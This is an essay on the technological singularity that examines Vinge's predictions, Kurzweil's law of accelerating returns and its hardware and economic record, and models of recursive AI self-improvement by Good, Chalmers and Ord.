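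The law alone would not prevent a singularity, because a straight line eventually passes any fixed level, including the human one, as long as hardware keeps doubling. In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge described how the doubling could stop. In his scenario, software projects that try to use the new hardware fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Large automated systems fail too, and their failures can be worse than human ones. For example, a bug in a fully automatic flight control system might send a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky, whereas a human controller occasionally makes two collide. Customers then stop paying for better chips that nobody can use, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's law ends although physics would have allowed it to continue, and research that relied on better computers stagnates. Vinge pictured elderly enthusiasts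 in 2040 wandering their retirement homes and asking where the Singularity was, and he called this period the Age of Failed Dreams.

He sketched three long futures after that. One was a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, and another was a golden age in which population declines peacefully and everyone becomes prosperous. In the third, which Vinge found much more plausible than the golden age, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He urged research on longer lives and settlements beyond Earth as insurance. He still regarded the Singularity as the most likely outcome that was not a catastrophe.

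### Can anyone see past it?

In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, Vinge said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The economist Robin Hanson wanted this examined more closely, so he invited 34 people to comment, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians email list, where many early transhumanists met.

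Under questioning, Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Many commentators would have accepted both. They objected to the stronger claim, which relies on the analogy that people are to posthumans as goldfish are to people.

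Hanson replied that a creature with human-level cognition can understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. On this view, a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, so the analogy does not apply to creatures that can. Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against this.

The programmer Hal Finney challenged the same analogy from the insect's side in a post to the discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Insects don't understand people in our sense, but they have a simple model of the world that works quite well even with humans in it. Butterflies avoid large animals, including us, and lice and cockroaches have thrived among us. So people might predict some of what posthumans do without understanding their thoughts. But Finney's examples are all species that survived contact with humans, and many others had instincts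 that worked well only until humans arrived.

Physics also sets limits. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that some goals will remain out of reach for any intelligence, and Vinge agreed that he had given good examples. If nothing can send a signal faster than light, for instance, no posthuman can either. Such limits rule out some futures but leave an enormous range possible.

Economic forecasts are more specific, but also easier to doubt. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, modelled growth since 10,000 BC with two modes. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience to consume limits investment, and in the fast mode only the world's wealth limits it. He estimated that the economy might switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half. Like the population curves, this forecast depends on a past pattern continuing.

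Once Vinge had softened his claim about understanding, the argument moved to timing. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years. Vinge expected much the same within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson took Vinge's reasoning to be that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and objected that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at a constant speed. He added that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much change in the rate of economic growth.

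Finney answered that computers might have been too weak to matter until they passed some threshold, and that their total power would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades. Hanson replied that even if total computing power determined the rate of growth, the doubling time might be about two years. That is roughly 41 per cent growth a year, far faster than any in economic history, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. He added that people had always had many more ideas than they could put into practice, and that the speed at which they absorb changes had long limited growth.

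Damien Sullivan argued on the same list that superhuman intelligence had already arrived, in the form of companies and markets. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company can build one. If that counts, humanity has already lived through a singularity, and most people involved found it ordinary. Vinge might answer that a company is made of human minds and so is not strongly superhuman. But he had come to think it more plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman would be little deeper than a person, and that everything beneath it would supply extraordinary intuition. A company in which a very good staff supports the chief executive is somewhat similar.

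The debate ended with Hanson exasperated. He concluded that Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" and was not willing to defend his dramatic opinions about speed. This was a little unfair, since Vinge had offered his view as one scenario among several. When Vinge ranked the scenarios that month, he put a very hard takeoff first, but his second was one in which no singularity happens because people never learn to manage complex software.

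Hanson and Finney seem to have the better case on unknowability. Bostrom pointed out in the same exchange that if nobody could know anything about what follows a singularity, nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of reaching it to another. Vinge's avalanche comparison only makes sense if people can partly foresee where the snow will go. His milder claim still holds, and it is a reason to be cautious about detailed forecasts but not to rule them out.

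### Vinge's signs in December 2026

Vinge's predicted window for the Singularity has four years left. In 2007 he defined the Singularity by creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and no such creature exists yet. AI has come much closer in some fields than in others. In mathematics it has solved some of the most famous open problems, and in November 2026 it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The pace surprised even optimists. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he had expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

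AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their work is not always good enough to use. Cognition's test *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades whether a project's maintainers would accept the code an AI wrote for it, and the best score in a comparison Anthropic published in November was 49.1 per cent.

The table sets the signs that Vinge named between 1993 and 2007 against this record.

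| Sign | State in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Approach:** developers train software instead of engineering it | Present | The strongest AI systems are trained neural networks |
| **Approach:** automation reaches high-level work | Present | AI proves theorems and writes most of the leading AI companies' code |
| **Approach:** research no longer runs short of researchers | Ambiguous | AI does a growing share of the work, but people still direct much of it |
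| **Approach:** radical ideas quickly become commonplace | Ambiguous | Vinge offered only his own impression as a measure |
| **Approach:** lasting technological unemployment | Ambiguous | Some office jobs are missing, but total employment has grown |
| **Arrival:** a runaway within days or hours | Absent | Progress is fast but still takes months |
| **Failure:** hardware curves level off | Mostly absent | Processor speeds stalled, but parallel computing kept growing |
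| **Failure:** demand for better hardware falls | Absent | Spending on AI data centres is at a record |
| **Failure:** large software projects collapse | Ambiguous | Vinge expected some disasters on either path |

His best prediction concerned the change in software. In 1998 he wrote that if programmers kept treating their work as engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches", the Singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years biological terms might describe the most powerful systems best. Neural networks became the leading approach to image recognition fourteen years later, in 2012. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he listed "training/teaching" among future styles of programming and predicted software that would waste huge amounts of computing in ways that nobody could easily trace. Both predictions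 describe present AI systems well.

Processor clock speeds stopped rising around 2005 because of heat, not a failure to automate design, though an observer at the time could easily have mistaken this for the levelling off that Vinge had described in 1993. Manufacturers responded with chips that do many calculations in parallel, which happened to suit neural networks. Customers are not losing interest. By The Next Web's count in October 2026, five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, most of it for AI data centres and related costs.

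Employment is much harder to interpret. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer people rather than laying workers off, and the researchers consider AI a possible cause.

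In 1998 Vinge specified that the sign was persistent unemployment and "not just job slots moving to new sectors". Total employment has grown by about 3.7 million over the same period, so the American figures look more like jobs moving between sectors. The fall also began only months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI could do little office work unaided, so something else probably started it, though AI could be making it worse now.

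Hanson's point about absorption also has some new support. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI had so far raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads had not risen to match.

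## What is Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and has it held?

Vinge used the steady improvement of computer hardware to estimate when a superhuman machine might arrive. Ray Kurzweil tried to explain why hardware improves steadily, and came to believe that the same cause had operated throughout the history of life and technology. Kurzweil had invented machines that read print aloud and recognise speech, and he began tracking trends to time his inventions. In *The Singularity*, a 2001 interview with the website Edge, he compared an inventor to a surfer, who has to catch a wave at the right moment.

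### How the law works

Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that an evolutionary process speeds up because each stage uses the more capable methods produced by the last. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, and their successors used those computers to design better ones. In biology, DNA let living things keep a record of earlier "experiments". Kurzweil says the first cells took billions of years to evolve, the main animal body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. The printing press took about a century to spread, and the web took only a few years.

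Kurzweil says that "order" grows, meaning information that fits a purpose. A random string of digits has none, and neither does an endlessly repeated 0101. In biology the purpose is survival. Fisher and Severini note that he extends the law back to the beginning of the universe and treats the spread of order as the purpose of technological change. But nobody has a unit that measures order in both a genome and a computer chip, so the law is hard to test in this general form, and the precise evidence comes mostly from computing.

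The performance of a single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then very quickly, and then levelling off as the method nears its limits. Kurzweil calls such a method a paradigm. As one paradigm runs out, investors put money into alternatives, one of which usually already works in some small market. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers shrank throughout the 1950s until they could not make them any smaller without losing the vacuum. By then transistors had a strong market in portable radios. Each new paradigm begins a new S-curve, and the succession of curves adds up to continuing exponential growth.

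This last step needs more than positive feedback. A series of S-curves gives an exponential only if each new paradigm arrives before the old one stalls and then goes proportionately further. Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, based on 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the fifth. Growth continued through all four changes of paradigm and sped up. Kurzweil calculated that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

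He attributes the speeding up to a second feedback. As computing becomes more useful, people spend more on it, which pays for faster progress.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress, judged by how quickly new paradigms replace old ones, doubles every decade. By his calculation, the twentieth century contained only about 25 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, and the twenty-first would contain about 20,000.

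The larger figure comes from applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The first decade of the century then counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. The choice matters little to the argument, because both methods give the twenty-first century about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth.

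A more serious problem is that counting years of progress requires someone to decide which inventions are paradigm shifts and how much each one matters. In the Edge interview, Kurzweil predicted that the next 25 years would bring four times as much progress as the whole twentieth century. Those years, now over, brought smartphones, gene editing and AI systems that prove theorems, while the twentieth century brought antibiotics, aircraft, nuclear weapons and the computer. American life expectancy rose by about 30 years in the twentieth century and has risen by about two since. Someone who gives overwhelming weight to AI could still defend the prediction, but on any broader measure it looks badly wrong.

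### The equations

Kurzweil's 2001 essay also contains a small mathematical model. V is computing power per dollar, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to computing power:

V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂V

Together these give dW/dt = C₁C₂W. The speed of growth is proportional to W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially.

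Since his data showed the growth rate itself rising, Kurzweil added N, the amount people spend on computing, which grows exponentially too. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to the total amount of computing, N times V:

dW/dt = kNW, where N = e^(gt)

Here k combines the earlier constants, and g is the growth rate of spending. Kurzweil's printed solution, with Ca, Cb, Cc and Cd as constants, is

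V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

This expression is an exponential of time squared, not the double exponential Kurzweil calls it. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so it equals Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²), and its growth rate rises by the same amount every year. The model would give that result if spending rose linearly instead of exponentially.

The equation he started from has a different solution. Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge is kN, so it rises exponentially along with spending. Adding up that growth over time gives

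W = W₀ × exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. This is a true double exponential. Neither formula reaches infinity at any date, so Kurzweil's claim that there is mathematically no rupture survives the mistake.

Kurzweil's smooth version of the singularity depends on his first assumption, that computing power is proportional to knowledge. He calls this conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. If each new piece of knowledge multiplied computing power by the same factor, computing power (V) would grow exponentially with knowledge (W), and the equation without the spending term would become dW/dt = c × e^W for some constant c. Computing power would then follow the curve 1/(t₀ − t), the same hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to population, and would reach infinity at the date t₀.

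### The curve and the hardware

Kurzweil fitted a separate formula to the twentieth-century data. Computing power, in calculations per second for $1,000, is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This formula is a true double exponential, so the algebra mistake didn't affect his dates. For 2023 the inner exponent is 1.23, and 3.4 to that power is 4.505. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.03, so $1,000 should have bought about 10^16 calculations per second.

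Kurzweil compared that with the human brain. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The curve passes that figure late in 2023, and he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of all human brains together by about 2049.

In the formula, the growth rate of computing power rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, or about 1.2 per cent a year. The model assumes that this rate rises in proportion to spending on computing, so spending should also have grown by about 1.2 per cent a year. In fact it went from almost nothing in 1900 to hundreds of billions of dollars a year in 2000. The curve may fit the century's data well, but spending must speed up progress much less than the model assumes.

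After 2001, hardware fell behind Kurzweil's curve. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a popular high-end graphics processor released in late 2022, cost $1,599 and performed about 83 trillion calculations per second at standard precision. That is about 5 × 10^13 calculations per second for $1,000, some 200 times less than his formula gives for 2023. Kurzweil had assumed that the simpler calculations neural networks need would be cheaper, and the card does perform several times more calculations per second at low precision. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 also narrows the gap a little. Even with both adjustments, the card falls short by a factor of more than ten.

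Kurzweil's predicted growth rate was also wrong. By his formula, the doubling time for calculations per dollar should have fallen to about 11 months by 2023. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that calculations per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Over twenty years, that rate multiplies calculations per dollar by 256, compared with about a million if they doubled every year.

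The economist Arnold Kling had earlier reported the researcher Ilkka Tuomi's finding that the data behind Moore's law tended to show a doubling time closer to three years, and noted how much this would matter for forecasts as long as Kurzweil's. Apart from disputes over definitions like Marcus's, the doubling time is not hard to measure, yet Kurzweil (2020) still put it at about a year in *celebrating*, an anniversary collection of essays.

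Part of the explanation is that, before about 2005, smaller transistors also switched faster, so Kurzweil counted a doubling in number and a doubling in speed every two years. Once heat stopped chips from running faster, only the number kept growing. Kurzweil expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and a sixth paradigm of three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over. Manufacturers now stack memory chips and build transistors upwards from the surface, but they still make nearly all chips from silicon by photolithography. These changes have extended the fifth paradigm, and the sixth has not yet arrived to make up for the lost gains in speed.

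In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil cut his estimate of the brain's computing power to about 10^14 calculations per second, largely because neurons seem to fire far less often than he had assumed. By the new estimate, $1,000 bought roughly a brain's worth of computing by the early 2020s, close to his original date. But the new estimate is 1/200 of the old one, and his 2001 curve would have reached it in about 2016.

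Nobody knows which estimate is right. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimated the brain's computing speed at around 10^18 calculations per second, ten thousand times Kurzweil's new figure. Kurzweil has long argued that such errors hardly matter, because computing power grows so fast that even a large one moves the date by only a few years. A factor of ten thousand is about 13 doublings, which would take about 12 years on his curve but 33 at the rate Epoch AI measured.

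### The record of the forecasts

Kurzweil has published hundreds of dated predictions, and estimates of their accuracy depend heavily on who makes them. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he put his own accuracy at 86 per cent in 2010 and that some independent estimates were much lower. His figure came from 147 predictions for 2009, of which he judged 127 entirely or essentially correct.

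Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, ran the most systematic outside checks. He split the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into separate statements and asked volunteers to grade them. The volunteers marked a little over 40 per cent of the predictions for 2009 as true or mostly true, and more than half of those for 2019 as plainly false. Kurzweil had expected, for example, that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. The volunteers came from an online forum and were not neutral judges, but their grades are probably more informative than Kurzweil's grades of his own predictions.

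The table covers some of his main forecasts from 2001, together with the dates for which he is best known.

| Forecast | Due | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | 2010 | Two or three years late |
| Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | About 2011 | Wrong |
| Computers read and model documents by themselves | 2010s | Roughly right, slightly late |
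| $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | About 2023 | Wrong by a large factor |
| AI can do everything a human can | 2029 | Open, and now plausible |
| Tiny robots can scan the brain from inside | 2030 | Open, but unlikely |
| The Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 looks much better than it did in 2001. In January 2026, *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reported that the forecast on the site Metaculus for strong artificial general intelligence was 2033. Many forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 survey of these changes, Zvi gives a little under an even chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027.

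Kurzweil deserves credit for holding to an early date when few others did, but AI has only partly followed the path he described. He thought the most compelling route was to copy the brain's design from detailed scans, which AI developers did not do. He also described training neural networks to read "all of the world's literature", which is close to how developers built language models. They made up for the slower hardware by spending billions of dollars on computing, whereas his forecasts focused on what $1,000 would buy. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, growing budgets will have provided much of the computing power that he expected to come from falling prices.

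Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 has become less extreme. He used to predict that people would multiply their intelligence a billion-fold by merging with machines. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes a lower figure from his 2024 book, "many millions-fold". Either would be an extraordinary change, and no existing measure of intelligence could distinguish between them.

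### Milestones and ceilings

Theodore Modis, the physicist whose list of milestones Kurzweil used, is one of his sharpest critics. Modis objects that the choice of events was subjective, including in his own list. Kurzweil answered by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and all of them show the same acceleration. But the bias towards recent events that may explain why Modis's list matches Panov's could also affect all fifteen.

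Modis also argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long, and that apparent exponentials are the early part of a logistic curve, which has a ceiling. The two are hard to tell apart at first. A logistic at 1 per cent of its ceiling is only 1 per cent below the exponential it began by following, and at 10 per cent of its ceiling it is only 10 per cent below. When Modis fitted a logistic to his milestones, he found that the pace of change was near its peak around the end of the twentieth century and would slow from then on.

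Kurzweil accepts that every paradigm reaches a limit, but he thinks the succession of paradigms won't reach one that matters this century. He calls the resources behind this succession "relatively unbounded", because each stage supplies better tools and a changing world keeps supplying new options. The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book in *Singularity draft review* (2005). In response, a reader named Tyler Emerson defended Kurzweil's view by citing the physicist Seth Lloyd, who estimated that known physical laws would allow a one-kilogram computer to perform about 10^50 operations per second. Another reader replied that a lot of things go on for hundreds of years and then stop.

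Lloyd's limit is distant enough to rule out a physical ceiling in the near future, but engineers can run out of affordable ways to improve a machine long before they reach it. The slower doubling since 2001 looks like an example. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains that Kurzweil sees curves like Moore's law everywhere. Modis's evidence for a slowdown rests on the same kind of list as Kurzweil's evidence for a speed-up, so it has the same weakness.

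### More research for each doubling

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this feedback in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing growth in the number of transistors on a chip with the research effort behind it. The number had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

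In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to N, the resources spent on computing rather than on research staff. If the same rule held for research, 18 times the effort should have made chips improve 18 times as fast, but they improved at a steady rate. The figures fit each doubling taking about 15 per cent more research than the one before, which compounds to roughly 18-fold over 21 doublings. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole, where the effort needed for a given rate of growth has doubled about every 13 years.

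Diminishing returns of this kind do not prevent exponential growth if research effort also grows exponentially, and Kurzweil could fairly reply that his law included growing resources from the start. But the findings remove the reason to expect growth to keep accelerating, and they imply that the trend depends on rising research budgets. Research effort on chips grew by about 7 per cent a year, faster than the economy, and no industry can outgrow the economy forever unless something cheaper than people starts doing the research.

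AI may now be doing some of the research behind its own progress, and Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a dispute over this. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it costs more research spending than the last. The evaluation group METR studied progress inside the AI company Anthropic and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Both could be right, since a growing supply of machine researchers could outpace the rising difficulty for a time.

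### Cheap computing in a large economy

Even if computing power per dollar kept doubling every year, economic growth might not accelerate. FAI quotes a passage from Kurzweil's 2001 essay, missing from later reprints, in which he argued that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year and that its long-term growth rate would rise double-exponentially. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004 and 2021, and the 2021 growth was a rebound from the pandemic. Growth also exceeded that rate in most quarters of 2025, but that is too short a period to show a new trend.

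In a 2005 review, Quiggin explains how fast progress in one industry can fail to spread to the rest of the economy. Whether it spreads depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose the price falls a thousandfold over twenty years. If the elasticity is 0.5, people buy about 32 times as much computing but spend only a thirty-second as much on it. Computing becomes almost free, but the economy grows only as fast as its other industries. If the elasticity is 1.5, spending on computing rises 32-fold, and the industry comes to dominate the economy and raises overall growth towards its own rate.

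Growth stays at about 3 per cent only if the elasticity is very close to one, a condition economists call a knife-edge. Quiggin thought the true value was a little above one and suggested it might stay near there because, in problems such as weather forecasting, each improvement of the same size requires multiplying the amount of computing. Vinge's mock law of software has the same form.

Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, distinguished between what people buy and how firms produce. If consumers shift their spending towards goods that are getting cheaper, economic growth can rise to the information industry's rate but no higher. Growth can rise without limit only if firms can replace labour and other scarce inputs with information. Software that drives a taxi replaces the driver, for example, whereas a better map helps the driver only a little.

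Nordhaus then looked for both effects in American data. Across 89 categories of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012, goods that became relatively cheaper tended to take up less of people's budgets, which suggests an elasticity below one. If firms were replacing labour quickly enough, productivity growth should speed up and capital owners' share of income should approach 100 per cent. Productivity growth had slowed instead. By one reader's count in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, five of Nordhaus's seven tests failed and the other two put a singularity more than a century away.

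These tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by the mid-2010s. They are weaker evidence about the future, because most of the computers in the data helped people do their jobs but could not do those jobs alone. An AI agent that can replace a worker would change the elasticity the argument depends on.

Kurzweil's main reply is that the statistics leave out most of the value. A smartphone does far more than a computer that cost $3.1 million in 1963, but it adds only a few hundred dollars to measured output. He also values the time Americans spend on social media at over $1 trillion a year, compared with about $36 billion in advertising revenue. Even if that figure is right, it is about 5 per cent of American output, which would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth over the fifteen years or so in which social media grew up. National accounts have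 always left out benefits of this kind, including most of the value of penicillin, so the omission explains the slowdown only if it has grown.

In October, Quiggin republished his review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), commenting that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. The joke is less apt in a year when AI has proved major theorems, but his economic argument does not depend on it. In November, Quiggin applied that argument in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) to tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for, which are becoming much cheaper as demand grows fast. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to take over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave most others largely unchanged, in which case investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres.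 He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible at present, partly because spending on tokens seems to have levelled off, but says nobody can tell for sure.

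## Could machines that design better machines cause a runaway?

Kurzweil's forecasts extended a trend that people kept going by buying and building more computers. Another argument needs no trend, only one machine that is good enough at designing machines. I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, made it in 1965 in a few sentences, which Ord quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Suppose somebody builds one. Then:

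1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
3. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Given the definition, the first two lines are hard to dispute. Good did not spell out how they lead to the explosion, but the natural reading is that people designed the ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer than people should be able to improve on it. Its successor is an even better designer and can improve on itself, and so on.

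One weakness of the argument is that "people" could mean individuals or a whole group. Thousands of engineers design a modern AI system, using decades of accumulated work and a great deal of money, so a machine could beat each of them individually without matching them all together. Many copies of the machine might match the whole group, which is why recent versions of the argument are mostly about how many artificial researchers a company could run.

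A bigger weakness is that machines could keep designing better machines forever without causing an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, that machine designs one 5 per cent better than itself, and each later gain is also half the size of the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. The argument therefore also needs the premise that each gain in ability leads to a further gain of at least comparable size.

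### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers used "AI" to mean a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond the smartest human as the smartest human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades after that, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it.

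The last step relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He noted that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. This suggests that a small increase in intelligence can greatly increase design ability. But Turing worked before the easiest ideas in computing had been found, and the thesis has to keep holding as those ideas run out.

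Chalmers's argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It applies to any ability that helps create systems with more of that ability, as long as other abilities people care about rise with it. If they did not, the growth would matter little.

So feedback alone is not enough to cause a runaway. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about current AI companies, where better AI may not help with the tasks that hold research back, and more research may not produce better AI. The strength of the feedback determines how fast the process goes and whether it speeds up at all.

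### When feedback runs away

The usual way to express that strength is an equation for ability A at time t:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here the constant k sets the overall pace, and r measures how much the speed of improvement depends on current ability. If r is 2, a machine with twice the ability improves four times as fast. Von Foerster's coalitions of people followed the same equation.

The time needed to go from A to 2A is proportional to A^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. When r is below 1, the doublings slow down. When r is 1, they all take the same time, and when r is above 1, each is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

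| r | First four doublings, in months | Time to grow about 1,000-fold | Infinite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 75 years | never |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | never |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 40 months | after 41 months |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 24 months | after 24 months |

All four cases involve positive feedback, since a more able machine always improves faster. But at r = 0.5, the feedback would take a lifetime to produce the gains that r = 1.5 produces in a little over three years. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is roughly the claim that r is at least 1.

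Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, published an early model of this kind in 1985. As Ord describes it, computing speeds double every two years until AI can do the research that keeps them doubling. From then on, each doubling makes the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. In this model, which is the r = 2 case, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, which add up to four years.

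Solomonoff's model leaves out the growing amount of research needed for each doubling. The figures of Bloom and colleagues imply that each doubling of the transistors on a chip took about 15 per cent more research than the one before. If each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, it takes about 57.5 per cent as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after 4.7 years instead of four. On these assumptions, the extra research delays the runaway only slightly. The model's much weaker assumption is that faster thinking is enough to make a better chip, since a new generation of chips also needs new machinery and factories.

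### Why the length of each round matters

Ord's paper asks how far results like these depend on the form of the equation. He replaces kA^r with a general function f(A), which can be any rule linking ability to the speed of improvement. Climbing from A to A + dA then takes a time dA/f(A), the size of the step divided by the speed. Adding up the steps from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives

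t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, the formula reaches infinity at the date t*, and growth has a finite-time singularity. With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, the total is 1. With f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the total grows without limit.

Ord's most interesting example is f(A) = A log A, which gives double-exponential growth. The total is log(log A), which also has no limit. Suppose A starts at about 2.7 (the number e). Under exponential growth, with k = 1, A would take about 229 units of time to reach a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros). Under A log A it takes 5.4 units, and after 10 units A has more than 9,500 digits, but it remains finite at all times. Kurzweil defended this kind of growth in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Hans Moravec, arguing that a finite world could not produce infinite knowledge.

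Raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 is a tiny change to the rule, but it makes the curve reach infinity after exactly 100 units of time. The original and changed curves start out so close together that no realistic measurement could tell them apart. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a coming singularity from the growth seen over a limited period without strong assumptions about the form of the rule.

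Ord then drops the assumption that improvement is continuous. An AI system has to exist before it can help to build the next one, so ability rises in steps. He calls the time each step takes the generation time, a term also used for epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Under the rule dA/dt = A², ability that starts at 1 reaches infinity in one year if improvement is continuous. If each round instead takes a year and adds A², ability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years, but it remains finite in every year.

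If every round of design takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount of ability. A finite-time singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly, because their total has no limit, whereas rounds of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 2. If the rounds shrink fast enough, the gain in each round need not grow, provided that ability eventually passes every finite level.

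This test is a poor way to rank dangers, because a process with no singularity can be far more alarming to live through than one that has one. Ord gives two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies ability A by 2^A. There is no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it is a number with about 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two units of time. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. This process does have a singularity, but after 50 units of time it has added only about 69 to the starting value.

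The generation time matters in practice because it probably cannot fall below some minimum. Ord says some rounds of AI improvement, such as rewriting the software tools around a model, take seconds. Training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. The short rounds affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects useful changes of that kind to run out unless the slower parts improve too.

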